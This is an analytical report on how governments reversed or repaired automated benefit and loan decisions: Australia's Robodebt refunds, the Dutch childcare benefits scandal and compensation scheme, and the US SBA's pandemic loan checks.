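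The Commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct and found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about 2014 legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The staff might have spent less time on the wording of letters if they had known about the advice.

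### The end of averaging in November 2019

The Solicitor-General advised against averaging in September 2019. On November 19, the government announced that Services Australia would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged tax data. Eight days later, in *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to, declaring that averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt.

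On May 29, 2020, the government promised refunds for debts raised since July 2015 that relied wholly or partly on averaging. Services Australia later confirmed it would also cancel any amounts still owing. The first count was about 470,000 debts, and by August the agency had found 525,648. By September 3, it had processed the debts of about 356,570 people and refunded $620.4 million. In November, the government settled a class action for a further $112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

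The refunds did not cover everyone whose income the department had averaged. The government excluded debts from before July 2015, although the agency had averaged incomes since at least the 1990s. Services Australia also initially refused refunds to people whose debts the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had upheld, which left them worse off than people who had never appealed. The tribunal had ruled on about 2,000 averaged debts, belonging to some 1,400 people. Manthorpe objected to the refusals in 2021, by which time the agency was looking for a solution.

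The ban on raising debts from averaged income alone is firmer than Michigan's 2015 order because it rests on a court's reading of the law, while a later director could have reversed the Michigan order. Services Australia appears not to have gone back to the practice. It is less clear that the government applied the lesson to other programmes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, yet in 2025 the government removed the override in aged care assessments.

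### Sorting the debts by hand

Services Australia had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so after the November 2019 announcement its staff had to go through them one by one. It continued to collect each debt until someone classified it as averaged. Staff had assessed 96% of the debts by the end of February 2020, so some people were still repaying unlawful debts more than three months after the government abandoned the method.

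Others waited longer because the agency did not suspend a debt if it saw "clear evidence" that the person had agreed to the averaged income. As the case of Mr S shows, a person could agree that the annual total was right without understanding how the department would use it. The government did not include these debts until its refund decision of May 2020.

In the 2021 report, Manthorpe concluded that the agency should have frozen every debt under the scheme at once and resumed collecting a debt only after confirming that it was not based on averaging. Services Australia replied that its systems could not easily do this without also freezing other debts the same people owed. Manthorpe thought a brief pause on valid debts would have done far less harm than continuing to collect unlawful ones.

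One complainant had a job offer but could not afford the petrol to get to work. The agency repeatedly refused an advance payment because of a debt under the scheme. It later confirmed that the debt had been calculated by averaging income, and refunded it.

Staff also made sorting mistakes. By October 2020 the agency had found that they had wrongly classed 102 debts as not averaged and left out another 11. These numbers are small beside half a million, but in June the agency had estimated that between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts might not be refunded. It checked 2% of decisions by proficient staff and all decisions by novices. The consulting firm KPMG judged the process reasonable given the poor records, but noted that the agency had accepted a high remaining risk of missed debts.

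Staff did not have to record why they had put a debt in a particular category. A recipient who received no refund would therefore have found it hard to challenge the decision, and a later reviewer could not easily repeat the work. Manthorpe asked the agency to write to everyone it had found ineligible and explain how to seek a review.

### Deciding cases without an average

About 240,000 income reviews were still open when averaging ended. Officers had to contact the people under review again and decide these cases from whatever other information they had. By September 10, 2020, the number of open reviews had fallen to 199,065.

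Officers who lacked payslips had no good substitute for averaged income. When people disputed a debt and neither they nor their employers could supply records, the agency told its reviewers to hold the case. This avoided another false calculation but left people without the formal internal decision they needed before going to the tribunal. Manthorpe recommended that the agency decide such cases on other evidence.

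Bank statements were also a problem because they show pay after tax, while the benefit rules use pay before tax. For people who had earned more than $18,200 in the year, Services Australia's calculator assumed that tax was spread evenly over the payment period. This was a smaller version of the assumption that had caused the scandal. The agency told the Ombudsman that it did not intend to raise debts from bank statements alone in future.

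The agency had also warned many people with open reviews that if they did not provide details, it might average their income and they could repay more than they needed to. Manthorpe recommended that the agency correct these warnings when it resumed the reviews, since people might still be responding to them even though they no longer applied.

### Pauses and the backlog

Debt raising slowed after 2019, but the return of manual review can explain only part of the slowdown. On April 3, 2020, the government paused debt raising and recovery across the country because of the pandemic. Services Australia began raising debts again that November and collecting them in February 2021. Further pauses followed in areas hit by natural disasters, and the agency gradually resumed raising debts from January 2022 and collecting them from that July.

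During a pause, a possible overpayment usually stays undetermined, meaning the agency has detected it but not yet decided whether the person owes anything. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reported in 2023 that the agency had nearly 1.5 million of these cases on June 30, 2022, worth $1.9 billion. Over the previous year, the agency had decided 51% of the cases available. It found no debt in 7% of its decisions, waived the debt in 32% and raised it for recovery in 61%.

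The agency also held $4.6 billion in confirmed debts, of which it had temporarily written off $3.7 billion. Those write-offs resulted mostly from the pauses, because the agency had finished reviewing the debts and then suspended collection.

The undetermined debt had been growing since 2018, when the department was still averaging incomes, two years before the national pause, so neither the return to manual review nor the pandemic started the growth. Unfinished Robodebt cases were probably a small part of the debt by 2022. Newstart Allowance, the unemployment benefit in most of Glenn's case studies, made up less than 6% of its value, while the Age Pension made up a quarter. The ANAO did not examine Robodebt itself, so its totals do not measure how much longer a case took once officers needed real evidence.

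The fall in open income reviews is more direct evidence, but the pandemic affected that too. The agency finished or closed about 41,000 reviews in just under ten months, and the national pause was in force for more than half of that time. In the months before the pause, many of the staff who knew how to do reviews were sorting the old debts. At that pace, the remaining 199,065 reviews would have taken about four more years, although the agency could presumably work faster once the pauses and refunds were over.

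The reversal therefore falls short on staffing, though the pauses make it difficult to say by how much. The ANAO also found that staff the agency rated as proficient missed its target of 95% accuracy when processing new debts in 2021–22. Computers detected 99% of the possible overpayments that year, so cases could arrive much faster than trained people could decide them.

The June 2022 totals also predate another pause. In February 2023, Services Australia and the Department of Social Services told the Ombudsman about a problem with income apportionment, a separate method of dividing pay between benefit fortnights when a pay period overlapped more than one. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) examines how the two agencies responded to the practice, which the Ombudsman had found unlawful and which had continued until the law changed in December 2020. An officer could make this error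 even with genuine payslips, so restoring the use of employers' records would not by itself have made every debt lawful.

According to AAP's *ombudsman seeks action over welfare management*, the agency began writing to affected people on November 6 about a pause in debt recovery. The federal prosecutor's office had already started notifying people it had prosecuted in the previous five years. Recalculation would have meant reviewing more than 100,000 debts, and the Ombudsman suggested the government might instead waive them on a large scale.

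## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the case-by-case repair that followed

For years the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It stopped their childcare benefits and demanded repayment, often for whole years at once. Families fell into debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. The scandal became public in 2018.

The Dutch scandal is often grouped with Michigan's and Australia's because an algorithm helped choose whom to check. In Michigan and Australia, a computer could produce a fraud finding or a debt that no employee had looked at. In the Netherlands, officials, not the model, decided whether people were entitled to a benefit, and they cut or stopped it in most of the cases the model selected.

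### A monthly list of risky applications

The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was part of the tax administration when it introduced its risk classification model in 2013. It described the model in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a December 2024 study of the manual handling associated with the model. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran the model on new applications and changes to existing ones before paying housing and childcare benefits. The model weighed a set of indicators to score each application's risk of error.

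Officials checked the highest-scoring applications against the legal conditions, and their conclusions determined what the agency paid. During the check, new applicants had to wait for their money, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount.

Over those 80 months the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, or about 1,160 a month. About 67,000 were for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected applications.

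In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the agency's use of nationality as an indicator in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it imposed a fine in December 2021. An analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

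Officials had little means of noticing this. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they knew the computer had rated a case as high-risk, but the agency did not tell them why. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 found that the agency had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

### Group investigations and the all-or-nothing rule

Most of the people who later received compensation had never been on the model's list. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the agency had recognized about 5,500 of them as victims by January 2024. That is about an eighth of the 44,000 people who eventually received compensation, though a count made now would give a somewhat higher share.

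Political pressure caused more of the harm. In 2013, after news that gangs had claimed Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians, the government stepped up its pursuit of fraud, and service to the public suffered. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they treated its customers as a group, and officials stopped benefits without establishing what each parent had done.

The repayment rule made even small faults expensive. In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 80% of it, or €9,600. The parent can prove paying €11,700 but not the last €300. A proportionate rule would allow 80% of €11,700, or €9,360, and reclaim €240. Under the strict reading that the agency applied until the end of 2019, the parent could have to repay all €9,600 for failing to prove payment of the full cost.

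The rule could also affect parents whom no one suspected of fraud. The agency pays childcare benefit as an advance and settles the amount after the year ends. If the childcare provider has not sent an annual statement, or its figures differ significantly from the parent's, the agency writes to the parent for proof. Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the repair, told parliament that the agency sent an average of about 193,000 of these letters a year from 2007 to 2018. About 87% of parents answered the letter or the reminder. The agency could reduce the benefit or set it to zero for the rest, roughly 25,000 a year. By comparison, the risk model selected about 3,900 childcare applications a year.

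The agency also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could disqualify them from a personal payment plan. In certain periods, it applied the label to parents whose debt exceeded a fixed amount. The size of the debt replaced a judgement about intent, much as an unanswered questionnaire did in Michigan.

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the committee concluded that the hunt for fraud had violated the basic principles of the rule of law.

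### How officials handled the selected cases

Several investigations had examined the model's design but had not established what happened to people after it selected them. For the December 2024 study, agency staff reviewed 2,400 files. The model had selected half of them, and the rest came from other checks in the same years, so that changes in the guidelines would affect both halves equally.

For each benefit, the agency drew equal numbers of files from six groups. In five of them, officials had stopped the benefit, cut it by a large share, cut it by a small share, left it unchanged or raised it. The sixth was people already recognized as victims. The average reclaim, 45% for childcare benefit and 42.5% for housing benefit, separated large cuts from small ones. Staff who had never handled cases from the model recorded each letter, phone call, reminder and objection, without judging whether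 the official had been right. Two outside professors, one of psychology and one of statistics, checked the design and the results.

For childcare benefit, the comparison files belonged to parents who received large sums, which the agency had considered a risk in itself. The table gives the main results for them.

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected because the benefit was large |
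|---|---|---|
| Official wrote to ask for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Official flagged the parent for manual checks of later changes | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Objections and requests for revision that succeeded | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
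| Recognized as a victim, outside the group chosen for that reason | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The agency concluded that it had no evidence of officials treating people more harshly after the model selected them, and that where the groups differed, the model's cases had often fared better. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks. Across both benefits, officials had phoned someone in 140 of the model's files and 83 of the others. Housing benefit accounts for 38 of the 57 extra files, and the agency itself found its housing comparison group unsuitable because officials had often checked those people shortly before and had no reason to contact them again.

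The clearest difference between the groups was that officials more often flagged people whose cases came from the model. The flag sent all their later applications and changes to manual handling, but it seldom led to a new request for evidence. The guidelines left use of the flag largely to the individual official.

The comparison also could not reveal harshness common to both groups of childcare files, because officials handled both under the same strict rule. Recognized victims made up 29% of each group, which suggests that such harshness was widespread. The sample deliberately included many bad outcomes, so 29% is not the rate among all parents, but the equal shares imply that how a file reached an official mattered less than how the official handled it.

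In the 100 childcare cases from the model in which officials stopped the benefit entirely, they had written to 92 parents. Two sent a complete reply. Of the 88 who did not, six received a reminder. By law, the agency had to send a reminder and let its deadline pass before stopping the benefit, but for some kinds of work it had stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder.

The study did not examine whether the model picked the right people or officials decided correctly. The agency applied the label of intent or gross negligence to about 12% of the childcare applicants the model selected and to fewer than 1% of the housing applicants, but the study had no comparison figures for this label.

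### Whether review had narrowed at all

The risk model chose which applications officials saw, without reducing the number they reviewed or taking decisions away from them. No figures exist on how long officials spent on each file, though they rarely made phone calls.

A stronger argument that review narrowed is that officials lacked information. They did not know why a score was high, and they often decided without hearing from the parent. But it is unclear whether officials before 2013 knew more or tried harder to reach people. If they did not, the later review was poor but no narrower than before.

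Officials also had little power to soften a result. They could decide whether a parent had proved the costs, but once they found a gap, the strict reading of the law did not let them award part of the benefit. Legislators and the agency's lawyers had created that limit, and it would have applied even if officials had picked the files at random.

The group investigations come closest to a real narrowing of human review. From 2013, an official could act against many parents based on a suspicion about one childminding agency, the reverse of batch approval. Parents lost the individual review that a person was supposed to give their file.

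The fault lay mostly in whom the agency selected, in the law, and in what its officials did. The Dutch reforms are therefore an imperfect example of a reversal. Human review had been bad from the start, so widening it after the disaster required more than restoring something the government had removed.

### The model withdrawn and discretion returned

The agency last used the model for selection in November 2019 and abandoned the strict reading of the repayment rule at the end of that year. In July 2020 its management permanently withdrew the model because it did not meet European data protection rules. The agency has said it will use the model again only for research.

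Officials at the agency also no longer stop a benefit at the same time as they send a reminder. The agency deleted all flags for manual handling that were more than a year old and tightened the conditions for adding new ones. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law. Dienst Toeslagen's *Jaarrapportage 2025*, the agency's annual report, describes a programme called "Ruimte in het recht" (room within the law), through which staff learn how much leeway the existing rules give them in individual cases.

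These changes affected the reviewer's power more than the number of cases. An official who finds €300 missing can now reclaim a proportionate sum, which probably protects a parent better than having a second official apply the old rule.

Meanwhile, the government had begun to compensate parents. Under an early scheme that Nextens described, wrongly accused parents got back the benefit they had missed or repaid, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for each half-year of distress. Someone with a correction of €2,000 could receive at most four half-yearly payments. Officials had to calculate each parent's compensation from that parent's history, and progress was slow.

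### €30,000 after a light test

Days after the parliamentary committee's report in December 2020, the cabinet decided to pay every victim at least €30,000. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the state secretary, thought this would be enough for about half of them. The tax administration knew of some 9,000 victims at the time.

To pay quickly, the agency introduced a light first test, with a full assessment to follow for parents who might be entitled to more. Linda, a Dutch magazine, reported that 25,946 people applied for the first round by the deadline of February 15, 2021. Almost 15,500 passed the test, and the agency provisionally rejected about 9,500. More than 11,000 parents got their money by May 1. Roughly 4,400 others had to wait, some because of an error and some because the agency could not reach them by phone. Parents could keep the full €30,000 even if their damage later turned out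 to be less.

The light test was itself automated. Its entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme*, dated June 2026, describes fixed criteria that divide applicants into those who are victims, those who may be and those who probably are not. The criteria include the amount reclaimed, any involvement in a group investigation or something comparable, and the label of intent or gross negligence. The agency says it used the algorithm because staff could not have reviewed more than 70,000 files by hand in a reasonable time.

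The entry contains two accounts of the role of staff. Under "human intervention", the agency states that an employee performs every case review and can depart from the algorithm's result. In the technical description, only applicants classed as possible or unlikely victims get a manual assessment. If the technical description is right, the first payment to a clear "victim" did not depend on anyone's judgement of the file. The two accounts may be compatible, since everyone could later have a full assessment, but by then the parent had the money and the government had promised not to take it back.

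The agency designed the test to avoid another wrongful accusation, and it accepted some wrongful approvals in return. It admits in the register that some people cleared for payment were not entitled to it, and that others who were entitled waited a long time because the test had left them in the doubtful group.

Another algorithm has tracked recognized victims since December 2021. In Algorithm Register's *Overview of the status of those affected*, from July 2026, the agency explains that the algorithm looks for duplicate applications, people under guardianship, and parents whose case has stalled or who have no personal caseworker. Staff check special cases by hand, and the agency acknowledges that the algorithm handles unusual situations less well. The algorithm mostly sends extra work to people. For example, an employee appoints a caseworker when notified that a parent has none.

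### Five years of full assessments

In a full assessment, a caseworker reviews the parent's benefit years and hears the parent's account, which takes priority over gaps in the files. About 69,600 parents had registered with the compensation office, UHT, by the deadline of January 1, 2024. The office finished the light tests at the end of 2024 and nearly all the full assessments a year later. About 360 parents remained, and the office could not reach many of them.

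Objections took longer. By the end of 2025, parents had filed 19,903, and the office had closed 11,200, half of them that year. An independent committee advises on some of these objections, and the average time it took to give advice once a file was complete fell from 28 weeks in 2024 to 21 in the last four months of 2025. IT problems and poor handovers kept an experiment with an outside team from speeding up the work. In December 2025, UHT had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, below the approved 1,962, and it struggled to recruit senior lawyers.

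The Dutch repair was slow even though it had enough staff, or nearly enough, unlike Services Australia when it went back to manual reviews. Each parent could be eligible for several kinds of help, and an assessment often led to a claim for further damage.

Those claims are now the slowest part of the repair. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, the foundation handling most of them, completed about 300 a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to additional compensation to receive an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen set up a taskforce to increase capacity and shorten the process.

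Parents who enter their damage on a government website may receive an offer within a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). An offer takes three times as long through the foundation, where parents tell their story to a person, and in some regions they first have to join a queue. Four out of five choose the foundation, although both routes calculate damage on the same principles. Many parents evidently do not want to fill in another form after how officials handled their paperwork.

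Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that in October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that parents can expect from municipalities. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not, for now, carry out its promised individual review of the files of all the children removed from affected families.

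### The letters that turned up

A weakness in the full assessments took years to surface. UHT often could not find copies of the letters in which the agency had asked parents for proof. If UHT could not show that the agency had asked at least twice before cutting the benefit, it could recognize the parent as a victim of biased treatment. It could do the same if a parent claimed to have replied but no reply was on file.

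This reversed the presumption in place before 2020, when a parent could lose a benefit because the agency had no reply from them. Afterwards, a parent could qualify for at least €30,000 because UHT had no letter from the agency. The caseworkers had time and authority, but policy determined the outcome on this point, and they lacked the information to question it.

In 2024 someone alerted UHT to a database that recorded the letters and the replies. UHT asked the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, to test the database, and they published *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* in February 2026. The auditors looked up one benefit year for each of 130 parents who had received compensation on these grounds. The database contained a request for proof for all 130 and a first reminder for 129. Other records matched, and the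 auditors saw no reason to doubt the entries.

UHT had compensated 124 of the 130 because it could not show that the agency had asked them for information often enough. Ten of the 124 had sent information, according to the database, and some of the others had sent it later, after a second reminder or the final decision. The other six of the 130 had said that they replied in time, but the auditors found no record of a reply.

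Palmen told parliament in a letter that month that she would let all final assessments stand. She did not want to put parents in doubt again or risk wrongly labelling them. She limited the use of the database to legal proceedings, such as a dispute over a year for which a parent had not yet received compensation.

On June 15, 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) said that NRC based its report on seven people closely involved in the repair and on internal emails and memos. According to these sources, officials had warned from the beginning that many of the parents had received the letters, but senior officials and politicians ignored the warnings, partly because they feared seeming to mistreat the same people again. Hart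 van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) noted that the mistakes also delayed help for genuine victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

If the figure is right, the government paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify, and almost half of the 44,000 recognized victims were not victims under its own rules. In its first response, the ministry said that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file, but it did not explicitly deny the claim.

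On July 10, Palmen went further and called NRC's account incorrect or incomplete. Her best argument is that a missing letter was only one circumstance that could point to bias, never a separate ground for compensation. A parent might still qualify because of other circumstances, the harshness of the old rule or a wrongful label of intent. She also argued that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not how people responded. But the auditors found that it also records replies, except those that arrived late or by another route.

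Other parts of Palmen's reply support the newspaper's account. She did not think it plausible that replies had gone missing on a large scale, and she confirmed that UHT staff had raised doubts before 2024 about the policy's generosity and about how so many letters could have failed to arrive. Managers had responded by reaffirming or slightly adjusting the policy.

The true number is unknown because UHT did not systematically record why it found bias in each year. It recognized about 34,000 parents because of bias in at least one year, so NRC's figure would mean that well over half of those findings were wrong. The auditors' sample cannot establish the number either, because it included only cases that depended on missing letters or replies.

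Palmen rejected a new assessment of every parent, calling it impractical and upsetting. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough for an estimate, and the parents in it would not risk losing money because the government has promised to reclaim nothing. The error rates of Michigan's unemployment agency are known because it re-examined tens of thousands of its own findings and published the results.

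### Selecting benefit checks in 2026

The agency still cannot check everyone. In 2025 it paid about 8.1 million benefits to 6 million households. Staff handled 250,000 calculations that the computer had set aside for them, and they examined tens of thousands of cases as part of manual supervision.

Since mid-2025 the agency has again used a selection tool for housing benefit, with what it describes as all the necessary safeguards. This appears to be the model it was piloting at the time of the December 2024 study, when it was also completing assessments of the effects on human rights and privacy. The agency said then that a person must always assess an application that a model has selected. Because this was also true of the old model, the protection has to come from better indicators, proportionate repayment and officials who try to reach people before they decide.

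The agency now uses a model that combines data from childcare providers with parents' applications when it settles the final amount of childcare benefit. Manual work has fallen significantly compared with 2022 and 2023, so human review has narrowed again in this area. This may be harmless, because with good provider data the agency can settle a case without sending the parent another letter, but that depends on the errors in the cases that staff no longer see.

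In a July 6 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) explains how the agency checks that parents who receive childcare benefit are working or, for example, in education. The agency compares applications with data from other public bodies, mainly after the year ends, and manually checks some of the cases that the data cannot settle. The ministry considers it unrealistic to check every application fully. It says that a partner's residence abroad plays no part in the selection. But it acknowledges that automated checks can less often confirm that applicants with a foreign connection are working, so these applicants are probably overrepresented among the cases from which officials choose. They can therefore face more manual checks even if the selection rule is neutral.

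The agency also changes some benefits during the year, before a debt can build up. It expected to send between 5,500 and 9,000 letters in 2026 announcing a lower childcare advance based on providers' data. Parents have three weeks to stop the change and can correct their details later. Failing to respond works against parents, as it did against recipients under Robodebt, but it leads to a smaller advance, which the agency can still make up, rather than a demand for repayment.

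Data from outside the agency can also be wrong. Early in 2026, incorrect figures from about 20 landlords led the agency to change the housing benefit of some 44,000 people, who would have had to repay an average of €200 each. It sent them incorrect notices around March 5 but fixed the error before collecting any money.

The agency is under pressure to check more. In 2025 it exceeded the permitted margin for irregular payments, which had dropped from about 4% to 3% for housing benefit's part of the budget. It attributes most of the uncertainty to private rentals, where it has too little information to test who is entitled. It has also started a new procedure for suspected abuse, in which staff first assess whether the payment was lawful and then, if necessary, whether the person was to blame. The procedure so far covers individual cases, but the agency planned to extend it in 2026 to linked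 signals, where it will have to avoid returning to group suspicion.

A government commission wanted to go much further and end this kind of selection. The cabinet set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism in 2022, in the aftermath of the scandal. The Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer) notice *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026) dates the commission's report on profiling to May 7, 2026, and its final report to June 8. NL Times reported on May 8 that the commission wanted a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

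The commission repeated the advice in its final report. According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), it fears that filtering people by postcode, education, income or similar characteristics can easily lead to unlawful distinctions. It pointed to the student finance agency, DUO, whose search for fraud with grants for students living away from home had mainly targeted students with a migration background. DUO's case suggests that other agencies had not learned the lesson of the benefits scandal on their own.

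Even under a ban, the agency would have to choose which of its millions of benefits to check. It could choose at random or pick only applications with missing or contradictory data, but the second method can still fall more heavily on people with ties abroad. Senators discussed the advice with former members of the commission on September 29. The cabinet was still planning its response as of October 14, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).

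## US pandemic loans: batch approvals, then manual review, then unfinished checks

In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, agencies mostly harmed people by accusing them wrongly. In the US pandemic loan programmes, the larger harm was to public funds, because the government paid many applicants who did not qualify. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that backs lending to small firms, relaxed its checks in spring 2020 to get money out quickly, then restored many of them over the following year.

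The agency ran two large programmes, which together paid out about $1.2 trillion. Under the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme (EIDL), it made repayable loans and paid small grants directly. Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), banks and other lenders made the loans and the agency guaranteed them in full. It later forgave these loans if the borrower had spent the money mainly on wages.

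### Disaster loans on a credit score

Before the pandemic, the Small Business Administration (SBA) received about 65,000 disaster loan applications a year. On March 31, 2020 alone, it received more than 680,000. By the end of July it had received over 14 million, according to *Inspection of Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020), a report by the agency's independent inspector general. That was more than 200 times the usual annual number. The disaster office had meanwhile grown from about 3,500 employees and contractors to just over 9,000.

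The agency normally used tax returns to judge whether an applicant could repay. In March 2020 it stopped asking businesses for them and began to treat a high enough credit score as proof that they could repay. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 27, then allowed approval on a credit score alone. It also restricted the agency's use of tax information, according to *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Applicants therefore self-certified when their business had started and what it had earned. Officials told GAO that tax records had been their main protection against fraud before the pandemic.

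A subcontractor's software checked each application against public data and a list of fraud indicators, then recommended approval or refusal. Nobody at the subcontractor read the applications. The final decision still belonged to an SBA employee.

### Batches of 25 to 50

At least two employees ordinarily had to approve a disaster loan, but the agency abandoned this requirement, known as the Rule of Two, for the pandemic loans. When the software found no major problem, the subcontractor sent the applications to the agency in batches of 25 to 50, and a team leader approved each batch with little or no review of the individual loans. An official told the SBA OIG inspectors that the agency counted the software as the first reviewer and the team leader as the second.

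The inspectors disagreed. The software could verify a bank account only about 60% of the time, and an application it classed as "clean" could still have several lesser warnings, such as a phone number that might not belong to the business or an applicant who might be abroad. Employees who read the files could have noticed patterns the software was not programmed to find, but a team leader who approved 50 loans in one action could not.

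Staff who opened individual applications had little time for each one. The agency wanted loan officers to decide at least four an hour, or one about every 15 minutes, and team leaders to decide 10 to 12, or one every five to six minutes. Even at a team leader's target pace, reviewing a batch of 50 one by one would have taken more than four hours. The software flagged one applicant's 38 applications as possible fraud or duplicates. Different loan officers handled some of them and approved at least two, and the applicant received $384,600.

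Although an employee still nominally approved every loan, the agency had therefore cut the number of reviewers and the time they had, and it had almost stopped showing them the files for loans approved in batches.

Some of the losses came from a flaw that additional reviewers might not have caught. Applicants could change their bank account number after the software had checked it. By the end of July, the agency had approved 281,414 loans, worth $14.3 billion, to accounts other than those on the application. Some of these applicants had only corrected a typing error, but others had switched to a company that issued debit cards online.

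The inspectors also counted $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address with another successful applicant. A shared address could be innocent, since an accountant might apply for several clients. But the agency also approved ten loans to ten bathroom renovation businesses in the same city, all using one email address that appeared to belong to a burrito restaurant. The inspectors found the restaurant but none of the renovation businesses, which had received $1.4 million. The borrower's name was listed as "Uber" on 1,148 loans.

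### The order of August 10, 2020

The inspector general's staff briefed the head of the agency on August 10, 2020, and the agency emailed new instructions to its loan staff the same day. It curtailed batch approval and told loan officers to research and resolve every flag before deciding on an application, and to record their work. They had to check Social Security and taxpayer numbers by hand for applications that looked like duplicates. GAO reports that staff reviewed every application manually from then on and stopped approving loans in batches.

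Some of the instructions took discretion away from loan officers by requiring them to decline any application with certain flags, such as a high-risk internet address, a location abroad, or an email address with full stops that could be moved to create apparent variants. An honest applicant who set off one of these flags could ask for reconsideration but had to supply more documents. The SBA OIG inspection covers money paid to the wrong people, so it gives no figure for eligible businesses declined under the new rules.

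Like Michigan's unemployment agency in 2015, the SBA widened human review while disputing the criticism that had prompted it. Management disagreed with all of the inspectors' findings and argued that the inspectors had not shown that ineligible businesses received loans, but carried out most of their recommendations. The inspectors described several of the changes as informal, so a later manager could easily have withdrawn them. However, the agency appears to have kept manual review until the programme stopped providing funds in May 2022.

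The change did not stop suspicious approvals immediately. Loans to applicants who shared an internet address rose from $62.7 billion at the end of July to $73 billion at the end of September. The agency approved some of these loans before August 10, and some would have been legitimate.

### Tax records in April 2021

Congress lifted the restriction on tax information around the start of 2021, and in April the agency began using it to confirm that a business had existed by January 31, 2020, and had earned what it reported. That month the agency also connected its system to Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that identifies, among others, people who have died or are barred from government contracts. Officials told GAO that applications with a match went to a person for review before approval.

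The checks did not always work. The inspector general sampled 278 loans and grants to people on the Do Not Pay lists and found no flag in the agency's system and no sign that a loan officer had tried to resolve the match. The agency had not checked applicants against all of the Do Not Pay databases. In a sample of ten payments approved after the tax check began, the inspector general concluded that the agency should not have made four.

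More human review helps little if reviewers cannot tell false documents from real ones. In December 2021 an applicant used a fabricated profit and loss statement to obtain $346,600 for a nonprofit organization. The agency had flagged the application for several reasons, including that it could not find the tax records, but staff cleared the flags after talking to the applicant and accepting more documents.

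By the end of July 2020, while it was still using batch approval, the agency had paid out about $176 billion in loans and grants, or 46% of the eventual $385 billion. By mid-2021, when the tax checks and new data analysis were running, GAO puts the total at over $210 billion, or about 55%. The agency had by then approved 97% of the 3.9 million loans it would ever make, so much of the remaining $175 billion presumably went to existing borrowers as larger loans.

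The agency could not apply the tax check to the earlier loans because it needed each borrower's permission to look at the records and had not asked for it on the original application.

### Banks take the borrower's word

PPP opened on April 3, 2020, a week after the CARES Act created it. Borrowers certified that they were eligible, and the agency relied mainly on lenders to review those statements. Before it issued a loan number in 2020, the agency checked only whether the same applicant had already applied. Lenders had to pay out each loan within ten days of approving it. The guarantee covered their losses if the borrower defaulted, so they had limited reason to check applications closely.

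According to SBA OIG's *SBA's Actions to Address Forgiven PPP Loans Subsequently Flagged as Potentially Ineligible* (2025), the agency cut or weakened checks at the start on the presumption that its own reviews after payment would make up for them. For PPP, then, the agency mostly moved human review from before payment to after it.

The Small Business Administration added a check before payment when the programme reopened in January 2021. Software compared each application with Do Not Pay and public records and applied 19 rules, such as whether the applicant had a criminal record, whether the business was still active, and whether it had been operating on February 15, 2020. If an application failed a rule, the system issued an error message or a hold code, and the lender could not pay out the loan until someone had resolved the problem.

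By then the agency had approved over $525 billion of an eventual $800 billion in loans, or about 66%. Those approvals made up only 44% of the final number of loans, because second-round loans were smaller on average.

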